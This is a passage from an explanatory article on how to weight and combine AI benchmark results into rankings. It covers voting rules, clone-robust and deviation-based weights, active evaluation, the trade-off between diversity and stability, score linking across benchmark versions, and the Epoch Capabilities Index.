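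Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which resembles Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two players each choose an agent. A player's payoff is the number of tasks on which their agent does better than the other player's, minus the number on which it does worse. The result is a set of probabilities over the winning agents. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners and repeat.

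Voting discards the size of each difference. An agent that scores 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 on three tasks beats one that scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, by two tasks to one. Clone protection also doesn't cover every agent that might be added. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of elections, to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. They show that adding a model can sometimes reverse the order of two others under any rule that uses only the tasks' rankings, handles every possible combination of them, places one model above another when it ranks higher on every task, and doesn't always follow the same single task.

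The rankings can still be useful predictors. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, from about 28,000 games and then predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents each player beats overall, predicted best, significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which awards points for each finishing position, was significantly worse than Elo. Copeland's rule is not clone-consistent, so the best predictor in this test does not protect against copies.

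### Weights from the distance between tasks

In practice, duplicate tasks are rarely exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that methods built for exact copies give no guarantee once a copy differs even slightly from the original. In their method, the evaluator specifies how far apart the tasks are, and nearby tasks share weight.

In this construction, each task is a point in space and covers everything within a fixed radius. A task's weight is its share of the total space covered, and where tasks overlap, the space is split equally among them. Suppose three tasks lie on a line at 0, 5 and 5.2, each with a radius of 1. The first covers a length of 2. The other two overlap heavily and together cover 2.2. The first task's weight is therefore 2/4.2, or about 48 per cent, and the others get about 26 per cent each. Adding a fourth task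 at 5.1 would leave the first task's weight at 48 per cent.

These weights don't depend on the agents, unless the evaluator uses the agents' results to measure distance. They also change gradually when a task changes slightly. However, Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the evaluator to choose the measure of distance and the radius, and both affect the weights. Two coding tasks may be close when compared by their text but far apart when compared by the skills they need. The weights also don't reflect how common a task is, so an evaluator who cares about frequency would have to apply them within each kind of work.

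### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend clone invariance in *Deviation Ratings* to games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. This lets them replace the player who looks for hard tasks with one who looks for tasks that separate the models.

In their version, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player gets its model's score minus the other's, and the task player gets the absolute value of that difference. The method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over all three choices from which no player would expect to gain by committing to one fixed choice. A model's rating is the change in payoff that a player should expect from committing to that model, so it is never above zero. Many equilibria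 may exist, and the method selects one set of ratings by making the largest expected gain as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

Marris and colleagues applied this to August 2024 results on LiveBench, which had 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each had a different strength, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Plain averages and Elo ratings did not tie the four models, and the two methods agreed closely with each other.

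The tie is reasonable if we know nothing about how the models will be used. For a buyer who mostly needs summaries, though, the summarising scores are more useful than a four-way tie. Like Nash averaging, the method also sets the task weights itself, so they can't reflect how common each task is.

### Choosing tasks during the evaluation

All these methods start with a finished table of results. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) study how to rank agents when filling the table takes a lot of resources. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. A good algorithm gets close to the correct ranking in few rounds.

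The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds, where zero is perfect. The error counts mistakes about which agents belong in the top three and, with less weight, mistakes in their order. The simulations had eight agents and 50 tasks, while the Atari test used real results for eight agents on 57 games.

| Method | Simulation, tasks mostly agree | Simulation, tasks often disagree | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
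| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings to reduce disagreement with the observed results. Proportional representation mostly samples from a smaller set of tasks, chosen to represent groups of tasks with similar rankings in proportion to their size. It did best when tasks often ranked agents differently. The plain average was excellent in the first simulation but was the worst method on Atari, where score sizes aren't comparable across games. Elo was never the best of the five but was reliable throughout, despite its known faults.

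Nash averaging did badly in all three tests, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. On Atari, the "correct" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the agents' rankings on the 57 games, each counted equally, and Nash averaging is designed to avoid equal weights. Active evaluation can reduce the number of evaluations needed to reach a ranking, but someone still has to decide which ranking to aim for.

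### Diversity and stability

Evaluators usually want a suite to cover many abilities and to produce a ranking that doesn't change for trivial reasons. Zhang and Hardt found that existing suites don't do both. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between tasks, on a scale from 0, when the ranking is the same on every task, to 1, when the rankings look random.

One way to measure stability in suites that average scores is to imagine replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on that task but preserves their order, so it is equivalent to giving the task less weight. The next step is to search for the combination of these changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

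Across seven such suites, the more diverse ones tended to be less stable. The correlation was 0.96 when instability was measured by counting reversed pairs of models, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest change in any model's rank. For eleven suites that combine rankings, tested by adding weaker models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The plots also include artificial suites at the extremes, which would raise the correlations if the calculation included them.

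The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82. When the search had to keep at least half of each task's answers, no task could count more than twice as much as another, but the search could still reverse 13 per cent of the pairs and move one model by 45 per cent of the length of the table. The milder reweighting checks described earlier changed rankings much less, but they didn't search for the most damaging weights.

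Some trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable. A suite made of 100 copies of one task is perfectly stable, because every task ranks the models in the same order. A diverse suite is unstable because the models have different strengths. It provides good information about those strengths, although it is a poor basis for a single ranking.

### Keeping scores comparable when the weights change

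Scores from before and after a change to p can't be compared directly. If an old agent scored 62 under last year's weights and a new one scores 58 under this year's, we can't tell from those scores which is better. The evaluator should give each set of environments and weights a version number and publish that number with every score.

If only the weights have changed, rescoring old agents is easy, provided the evaluator kept their results for each environment. If there are new environments, the old agents have to attempt them, as they did when METR replaced its task suite.

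If an old agent is no longer available, the evaluator has to link the two versions of the benchmark through agents that took both. Suppose three agents scored 40, 50 and 60 on the old version and 30, 38 and 46 on the new one. All three fit the rule that the new score is 0.8 times the old score, minus 2. An unavailable agent that scored 70 on the old version would therefore get about 54 on the new one. This estimate assumes that the rule holds above 60, where there are no shared agents, and that the unavailable agent's strengths resemble those of the three. If the new version has much more coding and the unavailable agent was unusually good at it, 54 is too low.

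### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a more elaborate form of linking for its Capabilities Index, the scale on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The index covers models that are years apart and often have no benchmark in common. In mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, linked by models tested on several of them. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using the curve from item response theory and treating each benchmark as a single item. The curve's steepness varies by benchmark and corresponds to an item's discrimination.

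Suppose every steepness is 1 and an early model scores 27 per cent on an old benchmark of difficulty 0, so its capability is −1. A later model scores 88 per cent on the same benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. The later model also scores 27 per cent on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3. A third model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73 per cent, which gives it a capability of 4. The third model is therefore five units ahead of the first, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

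That comparison depends entirely on the middle model. Suppose it had memorised some of the old benchmark and should have scored 73 per cent instead of 88. Its capability would then be 1, the new benchmark's difficulty would be 2, and the gap would be four units. With many linking models, unrelated errors tend to cancel out, but if most of the models had seen the old questions in training, their errors would all be in the same direction.

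The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI has to fix them. When it launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and planned to keep those scores roughly the same as it added benchmarks. Other models' scores can still change, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a new result can affect the estimates for models and benchmarks it doesn't directly involve. A quoted index score therefore needs a date.

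Linking also needs enough shared results. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect these to the public ones, so Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

The index doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because a benchmark entered twice in a joint fit of this kind counts twice. The result therefore still depends on Epoch's judgement about what to include. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field.

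*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on abstract reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on expert science questions like those in GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other, so the post uses four scales.

### When to revise the weights and when to report each environment

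The best reason to revise p is that the target distribution has changed, for example because a help desk's customers have started asking about a new product. Another good reason is that two environments turn out to be near-copies and nobody intended the extra weight. An unexpected ranking is a reason to look for mistakes but not to change the weights, since an evaluator who adjusts them after seeing the results can favour almost any agent that scores highest in at least one environment. It is safer to fix the new weights before testing new agents and to publish the existing agents' scores under both the old and new weights.

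If every agent now passes an environment with the same score, removing it can't change their order in a weighted average. But removing it lowers the averages and widens the gaps between them, which can make agents look less capable than they are at the work as a whole. If people still need the work that environment represents, it should keep its weight in a score meant to describe the work, although it is no longer worth much testing time.

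If users have different needs, no revision of p will suit them all. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and healthcare, each weighted by how often each capability comes up in that field. When there are only a few environments, it is better to publish the result for each one and say where the agents' order changes.

Suppose tasks 1 and 2 have equal weight and the weight of task 3 varies. Of the three agents at the start of this section, A has the highest average if task 3 has less than about 39 per cent of the total weight, and C has the highest if it has more. A buyer should therefore choose A if task 3 is a fifth of their work, and C if it is half. B never has the highest average, but it is the only agent that scores at least 80 on every task, so a buyer who can't accept a low score on any task should choose B.
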